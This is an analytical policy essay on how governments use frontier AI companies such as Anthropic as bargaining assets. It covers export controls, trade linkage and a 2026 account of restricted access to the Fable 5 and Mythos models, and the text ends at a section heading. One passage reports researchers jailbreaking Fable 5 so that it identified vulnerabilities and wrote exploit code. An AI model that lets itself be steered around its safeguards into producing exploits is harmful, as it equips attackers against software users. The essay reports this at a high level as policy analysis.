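# When frontier AI companies become bargaining assets between governments

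## What does it mean for a company to be a bargaining asset between governments?

In June 2026, G7 leaders meeting in Evian-les-Bains, France, discussed who outside the United States might use AI models built by a private company, Anthropic. The US government had just ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from its most advanced models. At the opening dinner, delegates and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed a possible exemption for a few "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

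Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the small number of firms that make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few countries have such firms. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. Most of their funding is private. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. A government that wants to offer this technology to an ally, or keep it from a rival, therefore usually has to act through a company it does not own.

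A company, product or person is a bargaining asset when one government can offer or deny its availability in order to get something from another. The government with legal power over the company where it is based is the home government. The asset can take four forms:

- Access to a product, such as the right to use a model over the internet. The model stays on servers that the company runs or rents, so the company can cut a user off within hours.
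- Infrastructure built abroad, chiefly data centres. A host country gets computing power on its own soil, and the home government can decide whether the chips to fill the building may leave.
- Permission to trade, for example a licence to sell advanced chips in a market that is otherwise closed.
- People. A government can bring a chief executive along on a state visit, or stop a researcher from travelling or from working for a foreign firm.

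### A three-part test

Governments restrict technology for many reasons and seldom publish the terms on which they relent, so it can be hard to tell whether an episode was a bargain at all. Three things have to hold:

1. Demand: another government wants the product, the facility, the permission or the person.
2. Control: the home government can grant it or deny it.
3. A tie: the home government makes the grant depend on a concession from the government that wants it.

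Where the evidence shows demand, control and a tie, the asset was *traded*. Where it shows demand and control but no tie, the home government had *leverage*, which it may or may not have used. A *side effect* is a measure a government took for other reasons, usually security, that became a diplomatic matter because people abroad lost or gained by it. The Evian talks began as a side effect, since Washington gave national security as its reason and the allies' requests came afterwards.

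It is hard to establish that the two halves of an exchange were tied. An agreement that lists both is good evidence, and so is a statement by an official from either side that one depended on the other. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a licence granted a week after a trade deal may have been in process for months. Officials also have motives to misdescribe what they did. A minister may boast of a bargain that was never made, and one who gave up a security control for a tariff cut will probably call it a security decision. Some apparent cases of leverage may therefore be trades whose terms stayed private.

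To see how the grades differ, suppose a firm in country A has built a model that finds faults in power station software. Country B has nothing comparable and asks to use it, and A's law requires a licence for foreign users, so both demand and control are present. If A offers the licence on condition that B drops a tax on A's farm exports, and the draft agreement contains both promises, A has traded access to the model. This is called issue linkage, which means making agreement on one matter depend on a concession in an unrelated one. If A's officials never mention the tax, but B's negotiators know that A could refuse the licence, A has leverage. If A closes the model to all foreigners after a bad security test and B's ambassador complains, the complaint is a side effect. The grade can change if A later offers to reopen access in return for the tax cut. The reopening is then a trade, even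 though the closure was a real security measure.

Two variations fall outside the test. In the first, the firm has released an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so A has little left to withhold. In the second, the concession comes from the company rather than from another government. In 2025, for example, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales in China as part of the terms for export licences (Fortune, 2025). Washington made that bargain with US companies, so the payment is not evidence that Beijing gave anything up.

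### Safety autonomy, disclosure and refusal

On the eve of the signing, the invented firm's testers might discover that the model can be tricked into attacking power stations. Without the deal, a delay would have cost the firm some sales. Now country A would also lose its tax cut, and the ministers who want that tax cut control the firm's licence. The firm could lose its freedom in three places.

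One is safety autonomy, a company's power to decide for itself when a model is safe to release, to whom, and with which safeguards. Companies usually set out how they will use that power in a safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous levels of ability and the precautions for each. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger controls when a model has high ability in cyberattack, in biology and chemistry, or in AI self-improvement. Anthropic used this power in April 2026, when it gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit software flaws.

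Another is disclosure, meaning what the company tells the public and outside testers. The standard document is the system card, which a developer publishes alongside a model to report what it tested, what went wrong and what safeguards it added. Much of this disclosure is voluntary, and companies already withhold a good deal without any government asking them to. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) notes that OpenAI chose not to reveal the size, hardware, training data or training method of GPT-4. We have to distinguish diplomatic reasons for withholding information from commercial ones.

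Refusal is a company's decision not to serve a customer, or not to allow a use, when the law permits it and the company's government wants it. Companies usually refuse through a usage policy, the part of their terms that lists what customers may not do with the product. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* recounts that when Anthropic put its Claude model on classified US government networks in July 2025, the Pentagon accepted terms that barred fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Early the next year, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use, and Anthropic declined.

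### The legal tools of a home government

The control that the test requires comes from law. The examples here are American because the United States has used its legal powers on AI companies more openly than any other country has.

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations under a 2018 statute. Ordinarily the bureau adds an item to a public list, and everyone who exports it needs a licence. It can also send a single company an is-informed letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for specified exports. The regulation that Commerce cited in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic allows such notice where there is an unacceptable risk of use by military intelligence in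 China, Russia or certain other countries. The bureau reviews the resulting licence applications with a presumption of denial. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need, and that the bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The June letter is useful for bargaining because it lets a government choose both the company it restricts and the customers it exempts. That gives the government something to offer each foreign government separately. After the letter, Commerce authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

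Export law also applies inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An American company that shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its California office is therefore treated as having exported it to India. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so the rule affects who can work on a controlled model as well as who can buy it.

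Whether *using* a model counts as an export is unsettled. Rozenshtein separates three things a government might try to control. A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but they never leave the company's servers when a customer uses the model. Particular outputs might qualify if they contain information needed to build or use something already controlled, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Access to the running model is the most doubtful case. The user sees an answer but never the code or the weights, so the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares access to cloud computing, which the bureau has treated as a service outside the regulations.

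The government would probably reply that access leaks the technology anyway through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The same essay answers by analogy that the deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can, with effort, work back from it to the source code. This is a strong argument about the text of the rule, but it is less reassuring about security, since distillation of AI models is common practice. The House of Representatives evidently saw a gap too, because in January 2026 it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The legal doubt did not delay the effect of the June letter, because Anthropic withdrew the models within hours. A legal power that is open to challenge can still be useful in a negotiation, as long as the company has to obey while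 the courts decide.

A procurement ban restricts a company's sales to the state. One American statute lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems to reduce "supply chain risk", which the law defines as the danger that an adversary could sabotage a system, hide harmful functions in it or otherwise undermine it. The Pentagon invoked this statute and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 against Anthropic in early 2026, as Mayer Brown explained that March. Such a ban can have effects beyond the contracts it names. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*, early reports indicated that some defence contractors stopped using the company's models while others waited to see how the dispute ended.

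Compulsory orders go further because they can force a company to supply something against its will. In the United States, the main legal basis for such orders is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require firms to put government orders ahead of others. During the same dispute, defence officials warned that they might invoke the act to use Anthropic's products more freely even without the company's approval, as the Associated Press reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). The government can also use the act to obtain information, as the Biden administration did in 2023 when it required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results.

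A government can gain influence over a company by owning part of it. In 2025 the Trump administration took a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. As a condition of Nippon Steel's merger with U.S. Steel, it also demanded the right to name a board member and a "golden share" that lets it veto company decisions. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that companies could nearly always decline to take part in earlier American industrial policy, whereas these arrangements followed official threats, in Nvidia's case a threat to ban exports. The legal basis for such stakes is thin enough that Congress has considered amending the Defense Production Act to authorise them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The government may take stakes in AI developers next. In July 2026 OpenAI was in early talks about giving it 5% of the company, according to *OpenAI proposes handing Trump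 administration 5% stake* (Irish Times, 2026). A government with shares in a developer would profit from its foreign sales, and so have a financial interest in deals over access.

### How bargaining differs from regulation

A government that uses these tools may simply be regulating. Ordinary regulation sets a published rule for every firm of a given kind, for reasons that concern the activity itself, and a firm that complies can get on with its business. When the home government bargains with a firm's product, release depends on what a foreign government does. The firm may meet every safety standard and still have to wait because a foreign parliament has not yet repealed a tax. The opposite case is more worrying for safety, because the home government licenses a product with inadequate safeguards once the foreign government has met its demands.

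Leaders of AI companies have asked for the regulatory kind of control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the G7 at Evian that "the citizens of the free world make the rules" (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, wrote the same month that government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risk, provided that the law also guards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein, who quotes Amodei, calls the June order a "standardless export letter" and wants Congress to write the standards. Published standards would make it easier to see when a licence departs from them, though they would not stop a government from trading access.

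### Published classifications of states and AI companies

Scholars and policy analysts have proposed several ways to classify relations between states and AI companies, most of which describe two parties. Singh and Reuel distinguish four modes, based on who acts and whether the act strengthens or weakens the other side. A state may subsidise a developer or restrict its exports. A company may build military tools for the state or threaten to relocate to escape its rules. Within each mode, they separate political, economic and technical mechanisms. They aim to correct the habit of treating states and companies as natural adversaries, and their classification does that well.

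But a bargaining asset fits the grid badly. Singh and Reuel list export controls among the ways states weaken companies, and serving as "strategic tools in trade" among the ways companies strengthen states. A government that withholds an export licence to win a concession weakens the company and uses it to strengthen the state at the same time. The grid also has no place for the foreign government being pressed for the concession.

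The Cairo Review essay instead ranks state control by degree. The first stage is visibility, which includes reporting duties and testing by outsiders before a model is released. The second is conditional permission, where the government has a say over certain deployments and users. The third is operational integration, with classified development work and government priority over computing capacity, and the last is outright nationalisation. The essay places the United States on a path of "soft nationalization", in which the labs stay private but operate like strategic infrastructure. It calls the Chinese pattern "state steering", because Beijing can already shape its companies through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power, and has less need to seize them. On this scale, a company becomes a useful bargaining asset at the stage of conditional permission, since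 a government that can only inspect a model cannot offer others access to it. The essay also warns that each increase in Washington's control over releases makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to foreigners, which over time would weaken the demand that the bargaining depends on.

Fried sorts positions by who should hold authority. In the American view, frontier models are strategic assets under sovereign control. The companies want to keep some say over who uses their models and how. Europe tries to regulate the technology while reducing its dependence on it. Fried includes the foreign buyer, but more as a holder of principles than as a party with something to offer in return.

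Segal treats the leading labs as geopolitical actors in their own right that could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or content rules. This usefully corrects the term "asset", which suggests something passive. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos on its own judgement two months before Washington stepped in, and no European bank had the model when the G7 met. European governments that wanted it had to persuade both the company and its home government.

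## Why do governments bargain with products they do not own?

In a negotiation, a government needs something the other side would find hard to go without. Private companies make many such products, and export law lets a government withhold them without buying the companies.

The economist Albert Hirschman set out a theory of this power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) and revisited it in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978). Trade between two countries seldom matters equally to both. The country that could more easily do without it can threaten to interrupt it, and the threat may work even if nobody carries it out. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing at interest.co.nz, sees the same strategy in Donald Trump's use of America's large market and lead in high technology. Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a country stockpiles resources and trades with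 reliable partners so that others have less power over it.

If Hirschman is right, a home government gains most from an AI company when foreign banks, hospitals and ministries rely on the company's model and their own government has nothing equally important to withhold. Customers cannot protect themselves by stockpiling, because they cannot store answers to questions they have not yet asked. Leicht, who writes on how countries other than the United States and China should obtain AI, makes this point when comparing AI exporters with the oil cartel OPEC. The theory leaves out the exporting company, which may not want to abandon a paying customer or serve a dangerous one.

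### Chokepoints

A few governments can put pressure on almost everyone, which dependence between pairs of countries does not explain. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces this power to the shape of global networks. Businesses prefer to connect through whichever intermediary already has the most connections, so a few central hubs emerge. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels, carries payment instructions between banks. It linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A government with authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network for a bargaining advantage.

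A government needs both the hub on its territory and laws and agencies that can make the hub obey. Farrell and Newman's example is the internet. The United States had the dominant internet companies and, after September 2001, collected vast amounts of information through them. But Washington had no institution that could force those companies to cut others out of the network, as it could force banks to do. Several administrations also believed that an open internet served American interests. For AI models, the export letter of June 2026 filled that gap, at least until a court rules on it.

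A government can use an AI company both to cut off foreign users and to gather information about them, since the company's servers receive the questions and documents they send. But a model is a weaker hub than SWIFT, because a firm that changes its AI model can still deal with everyone it dealt with before, while a bank that leaves SWIFT loses contact with the banks that stay. Farrell and Newman put the oil market at the other extreme because it has so many sellers that there is no single point of control. Frontier models fall between the two, because they have few sellers but each customer can switch on its own.

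### Negotiating abroad and at home

A government that controls a chokepoint still has to deliver what it promises. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) models diplomacy as a game on two boards, with leaders bargaining with foreigners at one and seeking approval from their own people at the other. Putnam calls this approval "ratification", which includes a Senate vote but also the cooperation of any group without which the agreement would fail, such as unions whose members would have to live with an austerity programme. A leader's "win-set" is the set of agreements that could win approval at home, and a deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

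On this definition, an AI company takes part in ratifying any agreement that promises its model. If it declines to supply the model, its government breaks its word without meaning to, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Fear of such defection can spoil later negotiations. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators promised to give up a customs rule that Congress then refused to abolish. Congress later had to guarantee a yes-or-no vote on future agreements, partly to reassure trading partners. A leader who expects a company to refuse has good reason to secure its consent beforehand or take away its power to object. In Putnam's theory, the groups that lose least if there is no agreement are the hardest to win over. This suggests that a developer with strong domestic sales will be harder to enlist than one that needs licences to expand abroad.

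Issue linkage can change the result at home as well as abroad. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Carter committed to decontrolling domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In each country, a powerful minority within the government already wanted the policy and used the foreign demand to overcome its colleagues. Putnam calls it "synergistic linkage" when people who oppose a policy accept it in return for something that only a foreign agreement can provide. Suppose most of a legislature opposes forcing an AI company to drop a safeguard. Members from farming districts might change their votes in exchange for a lower foreign tariff on grain, without changing their opinion of the safeguard. Officials who already disliked the safeguard could also now argue that an ally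 insists on dropping it.

An AI company differs from the other domestic groups in Putnam's model in two ways. First, a president may be able to order the company to supply a product, but cannot order the Senate to ratify a treaty. Second, the company can open its own talks with the foreign government, so it can take part in both the domestic and the international negotiations.

A veto at home can also be an advantage. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a passage Putnam quotes, that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions". During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least sixty-seven senators. A trade minister could likewise tell a foreign counterpart that the company will never supply its model without safeguards. The other side will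 believe this only if the company's position is hard to change, and a safety policy that the board can quickly rewrite is poor evidence of that. Schelling also warned that an immovable position can end in deadlock.

### When a state can direct its companies

Firms, rather than states, carry out most international trade, so a government that wants to use trade for strategic ends must be able to control firms. Norris (2010), in *Economic Statecraft with Chinese Characteristics*, a doctoral thesis that became a book in 2016, asks when it can. The book treats the matter as a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another that has aims of its own. Five conditions help the state:

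- The firms want what the state wants.
- The parts of the state agree with one another.
- There are few firms to control.
- The state has ample bureaucratic resources.
- The firms report directly to it.

According to Zhang, who reviewed the book, market structure and the unity of the state matter most. Market structure favors Washington because only a handful of American companies build frontier models, though having so few also makes it harder to replace one that refuses. Unity is more doubtful. In late 2024, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, expected both Congress and the new Trump administration to contain supporters of conflicting policies on AI exports. As for the other conditions, AI companies answer to their own boards and know more about their models than any agency does. They generally share the government's wish for foreign sales but may disagree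 with it about safeguards.

Norris developed the theory from Chinese cases, and even there the evidence is open to dispute. One case is the China National Petroleum Corporation in Sudan. Norris thinks the state had considerable control over the company after 2007, partly through its hold on bank lending. Verma (2016), in *Book Review*, calls the evidence circumstantial because the company had plenty of its own money and China had no oil and gas ministry. If Verma is right, ownership is a poor guide to control. A government might have more control over a private company that needs an export licence than over a state-owned company that needs nothing from it.

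### The company's choice

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these pressures reach a safety decision. A company is considering whether to supply its model for a use that it thinks risky. It refuses if

h > r + q·s

where h is the cost it puts on the expected harm, r is the profit from the sale, q is the chance that the government punishes a refusal, and s is the company's loss if it does. Let h = 50, r = 20 and s = 200, in millions of dollars. The two sides balance when 200q = 30, so the company refuses while q is below 0.15 and complies above it.

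At first only one department wants the sale, and punishing the company would take effort and attract criticism, so suppose q is 0.05. The right-hand side, which the harm must exceed for the company to refuse, is then 20 + 10 = 30. The company puts the harm at 50, so it refuses. Now suppose the government links the model to a cut in a foreign tariff. The trade ministry, the exporters who would benefit and the leader who announced the deal all stand to lose from a refusal, and q rises to 0.25. The right-hand side becomes 20 + 50 = 70, and the company complies, although neither the model's danger nor the company's estimate of the harm has changed.

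Because s is so large, each extra percentage point in q adds 2 to the cost of refusing, or a tenth of the profit from the whole sale. The government may not need to make a threat if executives have seen another company lose its contracts. The estimate of harm is also uncertain, because nobody can measure the chance of a rare disaster precisely, and managers who would lose 70 by refusing have a motive to settle on a low figure.

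### The government's choice

For the government, the value of the asset is

c·d·(1 − a)

where c is the concession it seeks, d is the chance that it can deliver the product, and a is the chance that the other side finds a substitute. Let c = 10 and a = 0.4. If the company has no say, d might be 0.9, and the asset is worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 5.4. If the company can veto the deal, d might fall to 0.5 and the value to 3.0. Removing the veto is therefore worth 2.4 to the government, which would pay up to that amount in subsidies, legal costs or political trouble to be rid of it. One way to do so is to raise q until the company no longer dares to refuse.

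In the formula, the veto is only a risk to delivery. If Schelling's tactic works, the veto also strengthens the government's bargaining position and raises c. But with d at 0.5, c would have to rise from 10 to 18 to bring the value back to 5.4, which is a lot to expect from a negotiating tactic.

An open-weight rival raises *a*, because no government can take back a model that a foreign ministry has already downloaded. The table shows what happens if good open models raise *a* from 0.4 to 0.7.

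| Value of the asset when c = 10 | a = 0.4 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Company cannot veto (d = 0.9) | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Company can veto (d = 0.5) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Gain from removing the veto | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Substitutes halve both the value of the asset and the gain from removing the veto. Good open models thus give a government less reason to override a company's safety decisions, though they also give users a way around those decisions. How far open models raise *a* depends on the task. Leicht puts them about a generation behind the frontier, which may be good enough for translating documents but not for defending a power grid against attackers with better models. Their developers may also stop releasing them.

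### How coercion encourages substitutes

A government that uses a chokepoint gives others a reason to build alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables, and Germany tried to develop wireless instead. Farrell and Newman cite this precedent and find the same reaction in recent cases. When Washington excluded the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from global supply chains, Beijing appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers. After Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT during the Ukraine crisis, Russia reportedly became interested in a payment system without a central authority that anyone could pressure. Farrell and Newman expect the fastest change if allies turn away, because Western European countries control important hubs themselves or could credibly set up alternatives.

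In the model, a threat might win a concession worth 5.4 today and raise *a* to 0.7. Every later bargain of the same kind would then be worth 2.7.

But building a substitute takes much longer than making a threat. In most of Farrell and Newman's examples, governments are only starting to look for alternatives, and they accept that Europe's attempts to finance trade outside the American system might achieve little in the short term. Leicht thinks countries other than the United States and China are very unlikely to be able to build frontier AI, because they are too far behind in capital, energy, chips and talent. The most ambitious projects elsewhere promise to match the computing capacity America had a year earlier. If a government protects its national champion by steering customers towards it, local businesses have to compete using worse tools. This suggests that a will stay low for the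 most capable models for some years, whatever Washington does. A government that looks no further than the next election may therefore find the threat worth using.

Countries can nevertheless raise a without building a rival. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, uses South Korea, Singapore and India to argue that technically capable middle powers put off commitments in order to keep access to more than one AI ecosystem. Leicht recommends matching the precaution to the danger:

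- Against price rises, a country needs software that lets it swap one model for another.
- Against a supplier that diverts scarce computing power to customers at home, it needs contracts with providers in several places.
- Against a complete cut-off, it needs secure infrastructure of its own for vital uses, and a second-rank developer in a friendly country, such as France's Mistral, to fall back on.

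Leicht calls a cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would destroy the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. Washington still sent Anthropic the June 2026 letter, which cut off allies too.

### The case for and against using AI exports as leverage

Americans were already arguing in 2024 about whether to use AI as a bargaining tool at all. The Carnegie article, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and academics, sorts opinion into three strategies: control, diffusion and leverage.

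Supporters of control want to keep the most advanced chips, computing clusters and model weights within a small group of close allies. They fear theft, and point to the Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015. They also fear seizure, as when Egypt took over the Suez Canal in 1956, and worry that if more countries joined the race, every developer would have less time for testing. Many expect AI to transform the balance of power within a few years. If they are right, almost no concession would be worth losing even a short lead.

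Supporters of diffusion want America to sell AI widely and quickly, arguing that customers it turns away will find other suppliers. Saudi Arabia, for instance, invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI while it faced restrictions on American chips. They add that US controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign competitors grow, and that Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mainly caused British firms to lose customers. They tend to think that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, so a brief monopoly on the best models would bring little benefit.

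The strategy of leverage is to sell in exchange for political concessions. AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe would ask only for concessions about AI itself. A buyer might have to report accidents, guard model weights against theft and check who rents its data centres. Others would demand that the buyer drop the Chinese supplier Huawei, support American positions at the United Nations or accept new terms of trade. These two versions compete because a buyer will give up only so much for access. A government that has already traded a licence for a tariff cut has less leverage left to ask for better security.

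The Carnegie Endowment article also describes the risks of such bargaining. Officials may misjudge how scarce their product is. In the model, an official who believes that a is 0.4 when it is 0.7 will demand twice the concessions the product can secure. Bargaining also takes time. Microsoft complained about the long wait for licences for its partnership with the Emirati company G42, even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment. According to Emirati sources, China pointed to the delay as evidence that the United States was an unreliable partner. If Washington gives each country its own allowance of chips, every government can also see how much the United States trusts it compared with its neighbours, and some will take offence.

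By 2026 the argument had shifted towards who sets the terms. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) examines the executive order of that June, which invited developers to give the government 30 days' access to certain models before releasing them to "trusted partners". The essay criticises the order for not defining a trusted partner and for leaving the choice to officials and the companies. Leicht, considering the buyer's side, wants long-term, government-backed agreements in which a country hosts computing capacity in return for assured access. Leicht thinks such agreements would also serve American interests, because allies that do not trust the supply may try to build their own. But a government has leverage only while it can withdraw the product, so the more binding the guarantee it gives a buyer, the less it can ask for later.

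### What the model leaves out

The two formulas describe a single decision, but governments and companies deal with each other repeatedly and care about their reputations. West Germany and Japan carried out their parts of the Bonn agreement more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. Carter could have gone back on his promise, but almost nobody in the administration treated the promise as irrelevant, because breaking it would have done harm at home and abroad. Putnam takes this as evidence that leaders do not cheat whenever they can. A government that wants others to believe its next promise will value the power to deliver at more than 2.4. A company that gives in once also teaches officials that pressure works, and its foreign customers may start to doubt its independence. Technology companies that cooperated with American surveillance worried about looking like "instruments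 of government", according to a journalist's account that Farrell and Newman quote.

The bargaining model also treats the company as one person. But managers may agree to a deployment that engineers refuse to build, so an agreement also needs ratification, in Putnam's sense, inside the firm. Suppose supplying the AI model would lead to resignations that add 25 to the company's losses. The company would then lose 75 in all by supplying it and 70 by refusing, so it would refuse despite the linkage.

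Courts can reduce the punishment. If the company expects a judge to restore three quarters of what it loses, s falls from 200 to 50, and the company can hold out until q reaches 0.6. This helps only if the judge acts before customers leave. Courts also affect which tools a government picks. Just Security argues that courts would immediately have frustrated a compulsory licensing scheme with no plausible basis in statute, and notes that the June 2026 order relied on voluntary cooperation instead.

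Some companies want the deal. The same essay argues that leading developers gain from an approved circle of partners because it protects them from competitors and lends them the authority of the state. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly welcomed the order, and the law firm A&O Shearman urged companies hoping to become trusted partners to approach the relevant agencies early. If that status is worth an extra 35 to the company in the example, r rises from 20 to 55. This exceeds the 50 the company assigns to the harm, so it will supply the model even if q is zero.

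## How was access to the strongest American models granted and withheld in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview. By July it was working out with the US government which foreign organisations could use its successor.

### A partner programme and a voluntary order

Anthropic released Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected companies and agencies use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers could exploit them. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls foreign diplomats complaining that the programme at first admitted only American participants. Anthropic later said it would add 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. American officials, by contrast, thought some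 of the company's partners were too close to China, and reportedly had a South Korean telecoms firm in mind, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Press accounts disagree about how binding it is. Park's *The Federal Gate* treats a later restricted release by OpenAI as the order's direct result, but Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) describes the order as voluntary and as avoiding a licensing regime.

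The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) supports Axios's reporting. It gave agencies sixty days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The administration has not published the framework. Under such a framework, a developer could ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to select those partners. A developer that does none of this faces no penalty. The section ends with a statement that it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

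That disclaimer limits only what this one section authorises, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already hold by statute. Commerce could still use export law, and did so ten days later. The order also leaves open whether a foreign bank or ministry could be a trusted partner, since the only reasons it gives for early access are secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure.

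Developers had bargained over the timing. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to partners, so officials would see a model before any outside customer did. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) instead describes the 30 days as a period before general release.

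### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. The public got Fable 5, which used smaller AI systems called classifiers to block dangerous requests about cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June, according to media reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

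Accounts of the next day conflict. White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Politico's sources said Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that this was a bad decision. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. The two sides agree that they were arguing about whether a model the company considered safe enough should stay on sale, and in this case the home government was more cautious than the company.

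Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model to any destination, or to make it available to any foreign national inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick justified the requirement by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

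Officials gave reporters other reasons. One told Axios that the jailbreak had prompted the letter, after a failed attempt to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

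In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reported that he credited the evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, and said that such letters do not need other departments' approval. The reasons vary, but all concern security, and none is a demand on another government.

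Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the jailbreak it had seen exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. It argued that applying the government's standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

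Anthropic later tested this claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If that is right, the order denied foreigners very little that the jailbreak could have given them, because other models could do the same things. But the tests don't settle how dangerous Fable 5 was. Anthropic was defending its own product, and it had said at the launch that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The government could reasonably have worried more about the next jailbreak than about this one, but it has not published the evaluation that would show whether it did.

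The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. This made the order a poor way to put pressure on particular countries. Commerce needed a list of names before it could, for example, restore access for Japan while keeping France waiting.

### The return of access

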